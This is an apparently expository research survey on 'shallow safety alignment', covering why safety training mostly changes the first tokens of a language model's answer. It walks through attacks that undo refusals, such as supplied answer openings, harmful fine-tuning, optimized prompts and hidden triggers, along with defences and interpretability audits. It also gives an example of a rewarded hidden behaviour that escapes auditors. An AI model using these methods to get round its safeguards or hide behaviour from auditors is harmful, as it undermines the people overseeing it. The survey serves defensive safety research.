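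Suppose instead that the model in the two-token example turns back at the second token in 20% of the answers that open harmfully. The gradient is now $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.168$ on the first token's logit and $0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.048$ on the second's. Once training has cut harmful openings from 30% to 1%, the second gradient drops to 0.0016, because the model rarely writes the openings from which it could learn to turn back.

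The best solution to the ordinary objective still includes turning back after a harmful opening. With $\lambda = 5$, the closed-form solution that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO turns back after 97% of harmful openings instead of 20%. Young's claim that standard objectives cannot produce this behaviour "regardless of optimization quality" therefore holds only when the earlier tokens have completely settled whether the response is harmful. In the more realistic case, the obstacle is that training rarely reaches the contexts where recovery matters, and supplying those contexts could help without a new penalty.

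### Later tokens the model already predicts

Lyu and colleagues start from the idea that a text becomes predictable once it is under way. For example, the rest of a sentence is easy to guess after "I cannot help with". They call a base model autoregressively consistent on a dataset if, for any small number $\varepsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model gives every actual next token a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$.

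A confident prediction is hard to change. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$, and its Jacobian is the table of how much each probability responds to each logit:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i}, \qquad A = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

When one token has a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, the squared entries of this table add up to less than $2\varepsilon$. For a probability above 0.99, that limit is 0.02. If $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the logits respond to the weights, the gradient of the probabilities at a late position is below $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$.

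The same limit applies to both SFT and DPO. In SFT on refusals, each late token contributes a gradient smaller than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/(1-\varepsilon)$. DPO's gradient consists of similar terms for the preferred refusal and the rejected harmful answer, all multiplied by one factor for the pair. Late tokens in both answers therefore have little effect, and most of the learning comes from the tokens that start the refusal.

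Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the actual next token in both kinds of response rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. The researchers point out that many words can continue an open-ended answer equally well, and they describe the result as evidence for a "soft" analogue of their assumption.

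The theorem's limit rules out nothing at that level of confidence. With a probability of 0.5, the limit $2\varepsilon$ is 1, but the squared norm can't exceed 0.25, the value for two equally likely tokens. The squared norm is $s_2 - 2s_3 + s_2^2$, where $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the sums of the squared and cubed probabilities. Since $s_3$ is at least $s_2^2$, the squared norm is at most $s_2 - s_2^2$, whose maximum is 0.25. The limit falls below this maximum only when confidence exceeds 87.5%.

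Calculating the gradient directly gives a smaller effect. The SFT gradient on the logits at one position has a length between 0.5 and 0.71 when the correct token has a probability of 0.5, and at least 0.95 when it has a probability of 0.05. The gradient from a typical late token might therefore be a bit more than half as long as the gradient from a surprising opening token. Answers also have many more late tokens than early ones. In a 100-token refusal with five surprising opening tokens, the gradient lengths for the other 95 tokens would add up to about ten times the total for the first five, although some of those gradients would cancel.

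An average of 0.5 could also come from a mix of tokens, half of them nearly certain and half very unlikely. The mechanism would then protect the predictable tokens wherever they appear and leave the unpredictable ones open to change, even late in the answer.

These gradient limits apply at the start of training. A further theorem extends them to later steps, but only if the probabilities vary smoothly with the weights and the learning rate is low enough to cap the total movement of the weights. Much of the resulting limit on late predictions comes from this cap. Suppose $\varepsilon$ starts at 0.01 and the theorem allows late predictions to change by at most 0.1. If the same smoothness limits held at early positions, the cap would keep predictions there from changing by more than about 0.22, which is too little to turn a model that usually complies into one that usually refuses.

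### The incomplete-learning account

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes that safety training starts a change throughout the answer but doesn't finish it at later positions. The proposed reasons are that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they have shorter chains of dependency, and that they influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

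Their evidence is mostly about finished models. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the tuned and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 by the twentieth token. They also counted "base-favored" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does. The count fell from about 45 at the first positions to about 35 after the fifteenth for harmful requests, and from about 30 to 25 for harmless ones. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting or common words.

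The falling KL divergence fits this account and the other two equally well. The paper defines a gradient magnitude for each position, and measuring it would test the proposed cause, but the paper reports no measurements. The proposed cause is also doubtful. Pretraining uses the same token-by-token loss, so if that loss trained later positions poorly, base models should predict later tokens worse than earlier ones, but Lyu and colleagues found that they predict them better.

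The token counts are hard to interpret too. A base-favored token is less likely under the tuned model, so it indicates that the position changed, not that training left it alone. The counts also compare the base model of Llama 3.1 with the tuned model of Llama 3, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety training.

In a more informative experiment, researchers adjusted the tuned model's logits as it wrote. They lowered the logit of each token that the base model favored more than the tuned model did, in proportion to the gap. When they supplied the first four tokens of a harmful answer, the tuned Llama-3.1-8B completed it harmfully in 47.5% of cases without the adjustment and 0.2% with it. The adjustment exaggerates a difference that training had already produced, so its success suggests that the small changes after the opening contain information about safety, contrary to Young's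 prediction that late changes are irrelevant to it. However, the effect may come from the fifth and sixth tokens, when it was probably still undecided whether the answer would be harmful.

### Early positions or deciding positions

These accounts are hard to tell apart using refusals, because a refusal's opening words are both the earliest and the most decisive. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, moved the decision later by instructing models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then the reply. They trained the models with reinforcement learning and compared them with models given the same instructions without that training.

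The KL divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. This pattern counts against the idea that the effect of training weakens steadily with position, although the required format also left the models little freedom at the first token. The pattern fits Young's theorem well. One of the two reward rules checked only whether the decision was right and whether a reply followed, so the wording of the reply could hardly affect the reward. When Ma and colleagues trained on only the tokens up to the decision, the models still became more robust, but they also refused more harmless requests.

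The result is also compatible with Lyu and colleagues' explanation, since a decision to refuse makes the reply predictable. The two explanations differ where the wording is uncertain but doesn't affect the outcome, such as a choice between two equally polite phrases. Under Young's theorem, reinforcement learning creates no pressure to change the model's choice at such a position, while SFT would still teach the model the phrase in its training examples. This may partly explain why SFT shifted far more positions than GRPO in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

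A theory of early tokens does not predict the isolated changes that the Qwen team found throughout the long solutions of models trained by RLVR. The covariance theorem allows for these changes if correctness replaces harm, because a wrong step can ruin a solution at any point. But using it to predict where they will fall requires estimating the chance of success at each position, for example by having the model finish the solution many times from there. Autoregressive consistency, which requires confidence at every position after $t_c$, does not describe these solutions. A local version, in which training changes little wherever the base model is confident, fits most of the changes in SimpleRL but not DAPO's reversals of confident predictions.

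With ordinary preferences too, the early tokens don't always determine the reward. Qi and colleagues got no improvement from DPO on the first quarter of each answer, and Liu and colleagues found that DPO strongly suppressed the marker that ends an answer. If the preference data favour longer answers, the decision to stop affects the reward, so the covariance theorem allows a large change at the end of the answer.

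The same reasoning applies to a hidden behaviour. If a developer rewarded a model for recommending a certain product in its closing sentence, the tokens that determine the reward would be in that sentence, and an auditor who compared only the openings would miss them. The auditor can't use the theorem to work out where to look instead, because calculating the expected reward at each position requires knowing what the developer rewarded.

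## Refusals and how far safety training reaches past the first words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They argued that this one weakness explains why several quite different attacks on safety-trained models succeed. (This is not the group that studied shortened preference data.)

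The argument combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The change is early: the tuned model differs from its base model mainly at the start of an answer.
- The change is easy to undo: a small intervention brings harmful answers back.
- The change is easy to undo because it is early: safety training that reached further into the answer would have held up better.

A behaviour can be easy or hard to train away whether it appears early in an answer or runs all the way through, so measuring where a refusal appears cannot show how durable it is.

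### What the opening of a refusal does

Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of misuse. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the answers rated 5. The tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a tuned 7-billion-parameter Gemma model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

The researchers then gave untuned base models the opening of a refusal and had them complete it. Without an opener, the base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. With an opener, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on which of five they used. For the base Gemma model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. An apology followed by "but I cannot" lowered the rate most for both models.

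Base models can already continue a refusal, so training could come close to a good score on this test by making a few opening words more likely. But the researchers added the opener only to harmful requests, so they had already done the difficult part, which is choosing what to refuse. An assistant has to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones that resemble them, and the experiment doesn't show how much training that distinction takes.

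Qi and colleagues tested whether tuned models differ from their base models mainly at the opening by measuring the KL divergence between the two at each token position. They used harmful answers written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safety training, because two models' predictions tend to match once both are continuing a refusal. If safety training reached further, the tuned model's predictions should differ from the base model's throughout a harmful answer. The divergence was still much higher at the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mainly changed the opening predictions even on harmful text.

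Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, and in RLHF a model that already refuses almost never starts a harmful answer, so it gets almost no training in how to stop partway through one.

### How easily refusals give way

The same study tested four classes of attack. In one, the attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers in 42.1% of cases with five supplied tokens and in 57.0% with forty, so most of the loss of protection seen at forty tokens had already happened at five. Prompts optimized to defeat refusals succeeded in 36.5% of cases, and drawing many answers to each request and keeping the most harmful one succeeded in 54.9%.

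The last class is further fine-tuning. When the model was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens of the training answers, and the model's predictions also changed most there.

Harmless training data also weakened refusals. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to summarize chat conversations, the rate of harmful answers reached 22.1% within ten steps and 25.5% after the full run of more than 600. They suggest that the tuned model assigns high probability to a friendly preamble, while the training summaries start immediately. In their explanation, training the model to skip the preamble on harmless requests also disturbs how it opens its replies to harmful ones.

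These results show that refusals were easy to undo in this model, but we can't infer the reason from the speed, since other tuned behaviours might disappear just as fast. The researchers tried two remedies to test the reason.

### Training a model to recover

The more direct remedy was to extend safety training to later positions. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the model saw only the request and the refusal, while in the rest the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer came before the refusal, and the model learned to refuse from that point. To protect its other abilities, they also trained it on its earlier answers to harmless requests.

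| Attack class | Harmful answers, original model | Harmful answers, recovery-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplied opening, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Supplied opening, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Supplied opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst of many samples | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

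The model's quality dropped slightly, with its AlpacaEval win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. On harmful answers, its KL divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as the researchers intended.

The original model already refused nearly all harmful requests sent on their own, so an auditor who tested only those would hardly have noticed a difference between the two models. The difference appeared when the models had to continue from partway through a harmful answer.

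The results for supplied openings are the most dramatic but the weakest evidence about causes, because the test closely resembles the training. The model also received extra ordinary refusal training, which may explain part of its resistance to optimized prompts. Deeper training did not make refusals durable. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still produced harmful answers in 55.2% of cases, and fine-tuning that planted a hidden trigger succeeded in 80.0%, compared with 90.9% for the original model.

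### Holding the first five tokens in place

The other remedy left the original model's safety training alone and restricted what later fine-tuning could change. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual SFT loss with

$$-\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\left( \beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}$ is the safety-trained model before the new fine-tuning, $\pi_\theta$ is the model during it, and $\beta_t$ sets how firmly the loss holds position $t$ in place. The effect is easiest to see in the gradient. It equals the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by

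$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

where $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its original one. At the start $\rho_t = 1$ and the weight is 1, so training proceeds normally. Once a token has become ten times as likely as before, the weight is 0.02 if $\beta_t = 2$, and learning at that position nearly stops. If $\beta_t = 0.1$, the weight is still 0.89.

The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They also tried the same value at every position:

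| Constraint on first five tokens | Constraint on later tokens | Harmful answers after harmful fine-tuning | Mathematics score after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Weak | Weak | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| Strong | Weak | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Strong | Strong | 0.5% | 2.1% |

The comparison between the two middle rows is the best causal evidence in the study. Both use the same starting model, harmful examples and treatment of every token after the fifth, yet harmful answers fall from 86.2% to 4.6%. Recovery training changed the data, the number of refusals the model had seen and its predictions throughout the answer, so any of these could explain its benefits. Constraining the opening tokens also reduced harmful answers from 81.6% to 1.9% on the tuned Gemma model, and it worked against two other kinds of malicious fine-tuning.

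The constraint has no effect at the first training step, when every weight is 1, so the researchers added a warm-up, raising the learning rate slowly over the first ten steps. Harmful fine-tuning produced harmful answers in 29.1% of cases with the constraint but no warm-up, and in 89.4% with the warm-up but no constraint.

When the fine-tuning data was harmless, the warm-up accounted for nearly all of the reduction in harmful answers. After training on chat summaries, 23.4% of answers were harmful with the ordinary loss and 23.1% with the constraint alone. The warm-up alone lowered the rate to 3.8%, and the two together lowered it to 3.2%. The damage from harmless data therefore seems to come from abrupt early updates, and a developer could avoid most of it without treating the opening tokens differently.

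The experiment supports the causal claim for one type of attack and one type of test. Harmful fine-tuning mostly failed on ordinary requests when it could not change the opening of the response. But the constraint barely limited changes to later tokens, so the model could still learn from the harmful examples there and might be more dangerous than the original if someone supplied an opening. A run with the strong constraint on later tokens and the weak one on the first five would show whether such a constraint works only on the opening.

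Deeper training reduced the success of harmful fine-tuning only from 88.9% to 55.2% in the recovery-trained model, which suggests that shallowness is not the only reason refusals are fragile. Adding the constraint and warm-up to that model lowered the rate to 5.2%, so harmful fine-tuning still had most of its effect on the opening of the response, even after deeper training.

### Safety signals deep inside an answer

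Recovery training used at most 100 tokens of harmful text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to 2,500 tokens. Ordinary safety-trained models refused almost every plain request, but after 25 tokens of harmful text their refusal rates on one test set fell below 10%. After 500 tokens, a version of Gemma-2 with recovery training still refused in 47% to 61% of cases, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary version. Recovery training therefore still works on longer texts than it used, but much less reliably.

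In these figures, a continuation counts as a refusal only if a stock phrase such as "I cannot" appears within the next 50 tokens. A continuation that drifted towards safe content without such a phrase would count as a failure, so a refusal rate of 10% doesn't mean that 90% of the continuations were harmful.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs of safety training that did not appear in the model's text. In chat models, a few special tokens, called the assistant header, mark the start of the model's answer. They inserted this header at many points in harmful and harmless answers and recorded the model's activations there. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on about 600,000 of these points from 30,000 conversations. It distinguished harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Probes that read the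 last ordinary token of the answer were consistently less accurate.

Some of the probe's signal may predate safety training, because harmful and harmless texts differ in their words and a model can learn to tell them apart in its first training on raw text. Running the same probe on an untuned base model would show how much of the signal comes from safety training.

A behavioural test gives more direct evidence. When the researchers reinserted the header partway through a harmful answer and let the model write a short continuation, well-aligned models usually refused. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text without the header. With the header, it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens.

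This result suggests that safety training tied refusal to the beginning of a turn rather than to a low token count. The header marks the start of an answer, where safety training taught the model to refuse. A new header creates a new starting point, and the refusal returns however much harmful text comes before it. The model can still refuse at token 500, but it rarely does so in the middle of a sentence.

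Some training recipes also affect later tokens without a new header. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer became after safety training. Averaged over positions 20 to 100, the log-probability fell by 3.3 with the baseline training and by 9.0 with a curriculum that presents the training data in stages. If these are natural logarithms, a drop of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, so even the baseline had a considerable effect well past the opening. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model refuses, since it may switch to other harmful words, but the models with the larger drop were also better at resisting supplied openings.

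Models also differ in how far their protection reaches. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a defence designed mainly against adversarial prompts. When the first 5 to 25 tokens of an answer were supplied, the defence lowered the average rate of harmful answers across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. For one of the five, Llama3-8B, the rate stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%.

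### Using the opening as a defence

If the first words of an answer strongly influence the rest, defenders can use them as well as attackers. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed that refusals begin almost identically. For 50 harmful requests, every refusal by Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill". Their method collects a model's refusals, counts the first tokens, and then makes every answer begin with a token drawn from that list. They tested it on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against eight attacks, and report much less harmful output with little loss of usefulness.

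The word "I" can open a helpful reply as easily as a refusal. It leads to a refusal because the tuned model, given a harmful request followed by "I", is likely to continue with "cannot". Much of what safety training taught must therefore be in the predictions for the second and third tokens, and in how those predictions depend on the request.

Ma and colleagues, whose models write an assessment and a decision before each reply, went further and gave the model a place to settle the question openly. The aim was to resist attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns, so that no single message looks dangerous. The average share of safe replies over five test sets was:

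| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9% | 46.1% |
| Instructions to assess and decide, no training | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| Trained, with a rule checking the decision | 90.4% | 93.4% |

The trained models also refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. So part of the gain in safety came from refusing more often in general. Attacks written by people were the hardest to resist, and Llama and Qwen replied safely in only 58.5% and 75.2% of cases.

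To test whether the written decision controlled the reply, Ma and colleagues overwrote it in 104 conversations. After a forced decision to refuse, even the untrained models always replied safely, much as base models did after a refusal opener. The untrained models gave far fewer safe replies when the forced decision was to comply, but the trained models stayed much safer. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision, even where the reward did not depend on the reply's wording.

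They also forced a refusal and then supplied the start of a harmful reply. A few tokens of this reply removed most of the untrained models' safety. The same training method reached different depths in the two models. The trained Llama model lost its protection gradually, while the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than its untrained version.

### Early changes that hold and deep changes that fail

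These experiments show that where training acts in a response doesn't by itself determine how well it withstands attacks. Ma and colleagues' training acts mainly on the tokens up to the decision, yet the models resisted most attacks by people who could write only the user's messages. Harmful fine-tuning defeated recovery training more than half the time, even though recovery training reaches far into the answer.

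If the opening of an answer decides the rest, that is a weakness mainly when an attacker can control or bypass the opening. Anyone who can write part of the answer or retrain the model can do this easily. A user who can only send messages has to get the model to choose a different opening, and better training can make that much harder. A claim that safety training is easy to undo should therefore specify what access the attacker has.

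Protecting the opening of an answer isn't enough to stop an attacker who can insert text in the middle. Lyu and colleagues found that models can turn to harmful content even after a long refusal if harmful text follows it. They conclude that the underlying problem is the models' tendency to continue whatever text came last, at any position. This tendency also makes attacks on the opening effective.

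### Where reasoning models settle a refusal

Reasoning models write a passage of thinking, often a long one, before the answer. Whether the model refuses could therefore be settled before the thinking, during it, or as the answer begins. Developers hoped that thinking would let a model reconsider a harmful reply, making the first few words less important.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found little sign of this in four open models with up to 20 billion parameters. They trained a probe on the activation at the first thinking token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random refusal above a random compliant answer, was between 0.84 and 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. The first word itself predicted almost nothing, so comparing opening words would have missed the signal in the activations.

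Ri and colleagues then cut the thinking short at various points and sampled eight final answers from each. On a scale where coin flips would score 0.875, disagreement among the eight was already below 0.2 after only 20% of the thinking. But coin flips are a lenient standard, because many requests are so clear that answers would agree without any thinking. A more informative test compared the models with thinking on and off, and between 70% and 97% of requests kept the same usual outcome. Thinking made three of the models comply more often and one refuse more often, so none improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

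The thinking text can also give a misleading impression of deliberation. Between 15% and 34% of the passages switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. The researchers sampled 100 answers from just before and just after each switch, and 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the outcome.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, emphasize instead the thinking a model writes before it answers. They had four open models write five passages of thinking for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, then sampled five answers from every passage. Answers that shared a passage agreed much more closely than answers that shared only the request. For some requests, then, whether the model refused depended on which passage of thinking it had written.

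They looked more closely at 32 such requests for each of two models, resampling the rest of the text after every sentence. In a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. In one case, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome settled more gradually.

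The two studies are compatible because they explain different kinds of variation in refusals. Ri and colleagues predicted which requests a model refuses, and most of the information needed to predict that is in the request. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests that the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with, so the difference had to arise in the thinking. The outcome is mostly settled before any thinking when a request is clear, but the thinking can decide borderline cases, and in at least one model its first sentence often does.

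### Where reasoning models lose a refusal

Some reasoning models answer harmful requests that similar models without reasoning would refuse. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with ordinary assistants from the same families, measuring how strongly each model's activations pointed in directions associated with refusal. While the models read a harmful request, this refusal signal in the reasoning models partly matched that in the assistants, but it dropped sharply at the first generated token.

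This drop alone could be harmless, because an assistant's first token starts its refusal when it refuses, whereas a reasoning model usually begins with "Okay" or "Alright" even when it later refuses. The intervention is more convincing evidence. Starting the thinking with a single safety-related word reduced harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Longer phrases were mostly no better.

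Yang and colleagues then trained one artificial token to put in that place and left the model's other weights unchanged. The rates fell to 2.2% and 4.8%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 11.6% in the larger model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the smaller one. Adversarial prompts still succeeded in roughly 16% to 25% of cases. The same kind of token trained for the front of the user's message gave no protection.

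In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high during the thinking, then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Switching off 3% of the attention heads, the components that move information between positions, reduced the share of harmful answers to below 10%.

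Both studies included the same two smaller DeepSeek-R1 models, so the choice of models alone doesn't explain the conflict. They also measured different things. Yang and colleagues used directions taken from ordinary assistants, while Yin and colleagues trained a probe on the last token of complete texts. Each signal may respond strongly to a change of format, such as the start or end of the thinking. The interventions agree better than the measurements do, since changing either point made the models safer. That counts against these models having one critical position.

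*What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small medical study, suggests why a model can detect danger and still comply. It examined a model's internal signals while the model read unsafe clinical requests and while it answered. Signs of concern appeared during reading for 11 of the 14 requests that the model refused and for none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal appeared mainly at the start of the answer. For six other requests, the model showed the same concern but no signs of refusal, and it complied. The rates are uncertain with so few cases, but recognizing a harmful request and refusing it appear to be separate steps, and only the refusal is concentrated at the start of the answer.

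Longer thinking doesn't reliably correct a harmful start. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that the thinking of four reasoning models rarely included harmful options. When it did, the final answer tended to become more harmful.

Developers can respond by training models to decide whether a request is safe to answer before they start reasoning, as *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) does. Its models refused most harmful requests. They still refused some harmless ones, but fewer than a competing method did. Ri and colleagues found a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones in most of the nine defences they tested. One defence lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its rate of refusing harmless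 ones from 6.0% to 44.6%.

### Which models the tests cover

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the original measurements of shallow alignment come from two models released by early 2024. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that the latest open models, including reasoning models, were still susceptible to attacks that supply the opening of the response, and that larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

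Evidence on closed models is thinner. Zhang and colleagues tested only one, Claude Sonnet 4. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) covers 32 open models and eight commercial ones, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It warns that commercial services create a safety risk when they let users write the beginning of an answer. Developers have since replaced these models, and none of the studies tests the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

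The tests on closed models also measure only how easy refusals are to undo. Measuring whether safety training's changes are concentrated in the first few tokens requires the base model and its probabilities at every position, which companies rarely release for their strongest systems. Testing whether that concentration makes refusals fragile requires retraining the model under different constraints. Only the developers can do either for current frontier models.

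## Changes inside the model

A change at one output position can come from any part of the network. When tuning replaces "The" with "I" at the start of an answer, it may have adjusted only the last step, which converts the model's internal state into a word, or it may have changed how the model processes the request from the beginning. A small, simple internal change would be easier for an auditor to find and describe. Researchers have looked for one in the concepts a model represents, in how it uses them to reach an answer, and in its weights.

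### A shared dictionary for two models

An activation, the vector of numbers inside a model at one layer and token position, usually mixes many concepts, so comparing raw activations reveals little about what changed. A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, breaks the activations of two models into one shared list of features, called latents. At each position $x$ in a text it computes a single strength $f_j(x)$ for each latent $j$, which is zero for most of them, and uses these strengths to rebuild both models' activations:

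$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Each latent has a separate direction $d_j$ for each model, and the $b$ terms are constants. If only the chat model uses a concept, training should shrink the base-model direction of that concept's latent to zero. Researchers call such a latent chat-only.

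Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the standard crosscoder produces many false chat-only latents. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model, at the middle layer. To keep most strengths at zero, the standard version adds a penalty, known as an L1 penalty, to the reconstruction error:

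$$\sum_j f_j(x) \left( \|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| \right)$$

This penalty can make a concept look exclusive to the chat model when the base model also has it. If the concept is weaker in the base model, keeping a base direction may add more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error, so training sets that direction to zero. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent, because the total penalty is the same either way. A shared latent with strength 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2, and two single-model latents with the same strength and length have a combined penalty of 2.

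To expose false chat-only latents, the researchers introduced latent scaling. They take the chat direction of a latent and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\| \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\|^2$$

They calculate $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat model's activations and divide the first number by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Most of the 3,176 latents the standard crosscoder marked as chat-only failed a version of this test.

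A different training loss, BatchTopK, mostly solved the problem. It drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text, about 100 per position in this experiment. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a useful base direction to zero, and splitting a concept between two latents uses two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the chat-only latents from this version passed the test, and many were easy to interpret. Some responded to questions about the model's own feelings, some to false statements by the user, and several to different grounds for refusing.

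Minder and colleagues then tested whether these latents affect what the model writes. They fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much adding latents closed the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Near the start of the answer (tokens 2 to 10), the more chat-specific half of the latents they tested closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. The whole dictionary closed 78% there but only 59% over full answers, where the part of the activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A crosscoder therefore describes the change at the opening much better than the smaller changes later, and an auditor who reads only its latents could miss much of what happens after the first sentence.

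### Features at the boundaries between turns

Chat models use template tokens to mark where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on these tokens. When they used the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the predictions came as close to the chat model's as they had with the more chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly closer, though some of the gap remained. This fits the earlier finding that reinserting the assistant header partway through a harmful answer can bring back a refusal.

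Much of the internal change therefore also falls at a few positions, but mostly not the ones where the output changes. The template tokens come before the answer, and the largest differences in prediction come just after them. An auditor who compares only the words of the answer would see the effect but miss the earlier internal change that led to it. The change at a template token can also be complex, because the token follows the whole user message and its activation can combine information from all of it.

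These results come from one layer of a small model, although the researchers saw similar differences between the two kinds of crosscoder in other model families. The method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. It also compares a base model with the finished chat model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

### A preference-tuned model against its starting point

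*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of preference tuning. It compared Gemma-2-9b-it, which Google had already tuned as an assistant, with a version given a further round of SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model. A BatchTopK crosscoder trained on the two found no latents specific to either model. The researchers suggest that SimPO adjusted the model's behaviour within a narrow range and did not create new representations. The crosscoder may also have been too coarse to detect small differences, because it has a limited number of latents and uses them for whatever explains most of the activations.

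They then compared each assistant with the pretrained model and found 113 latents specific to the original assistant and 92 specific to the SimPO version. A language model sorted these into groups:

| Group of features | Share in original | Share after SimPO | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages and style | 6.3% | 9.0% | +43.8% |
| Safety and moderation | 16.1% | 21.4% | +32.8% |
| Information processing | 17.0% | 18.0% | +6.0% |
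| Format and structure | 10.7% | 11.2% | +4.9% |
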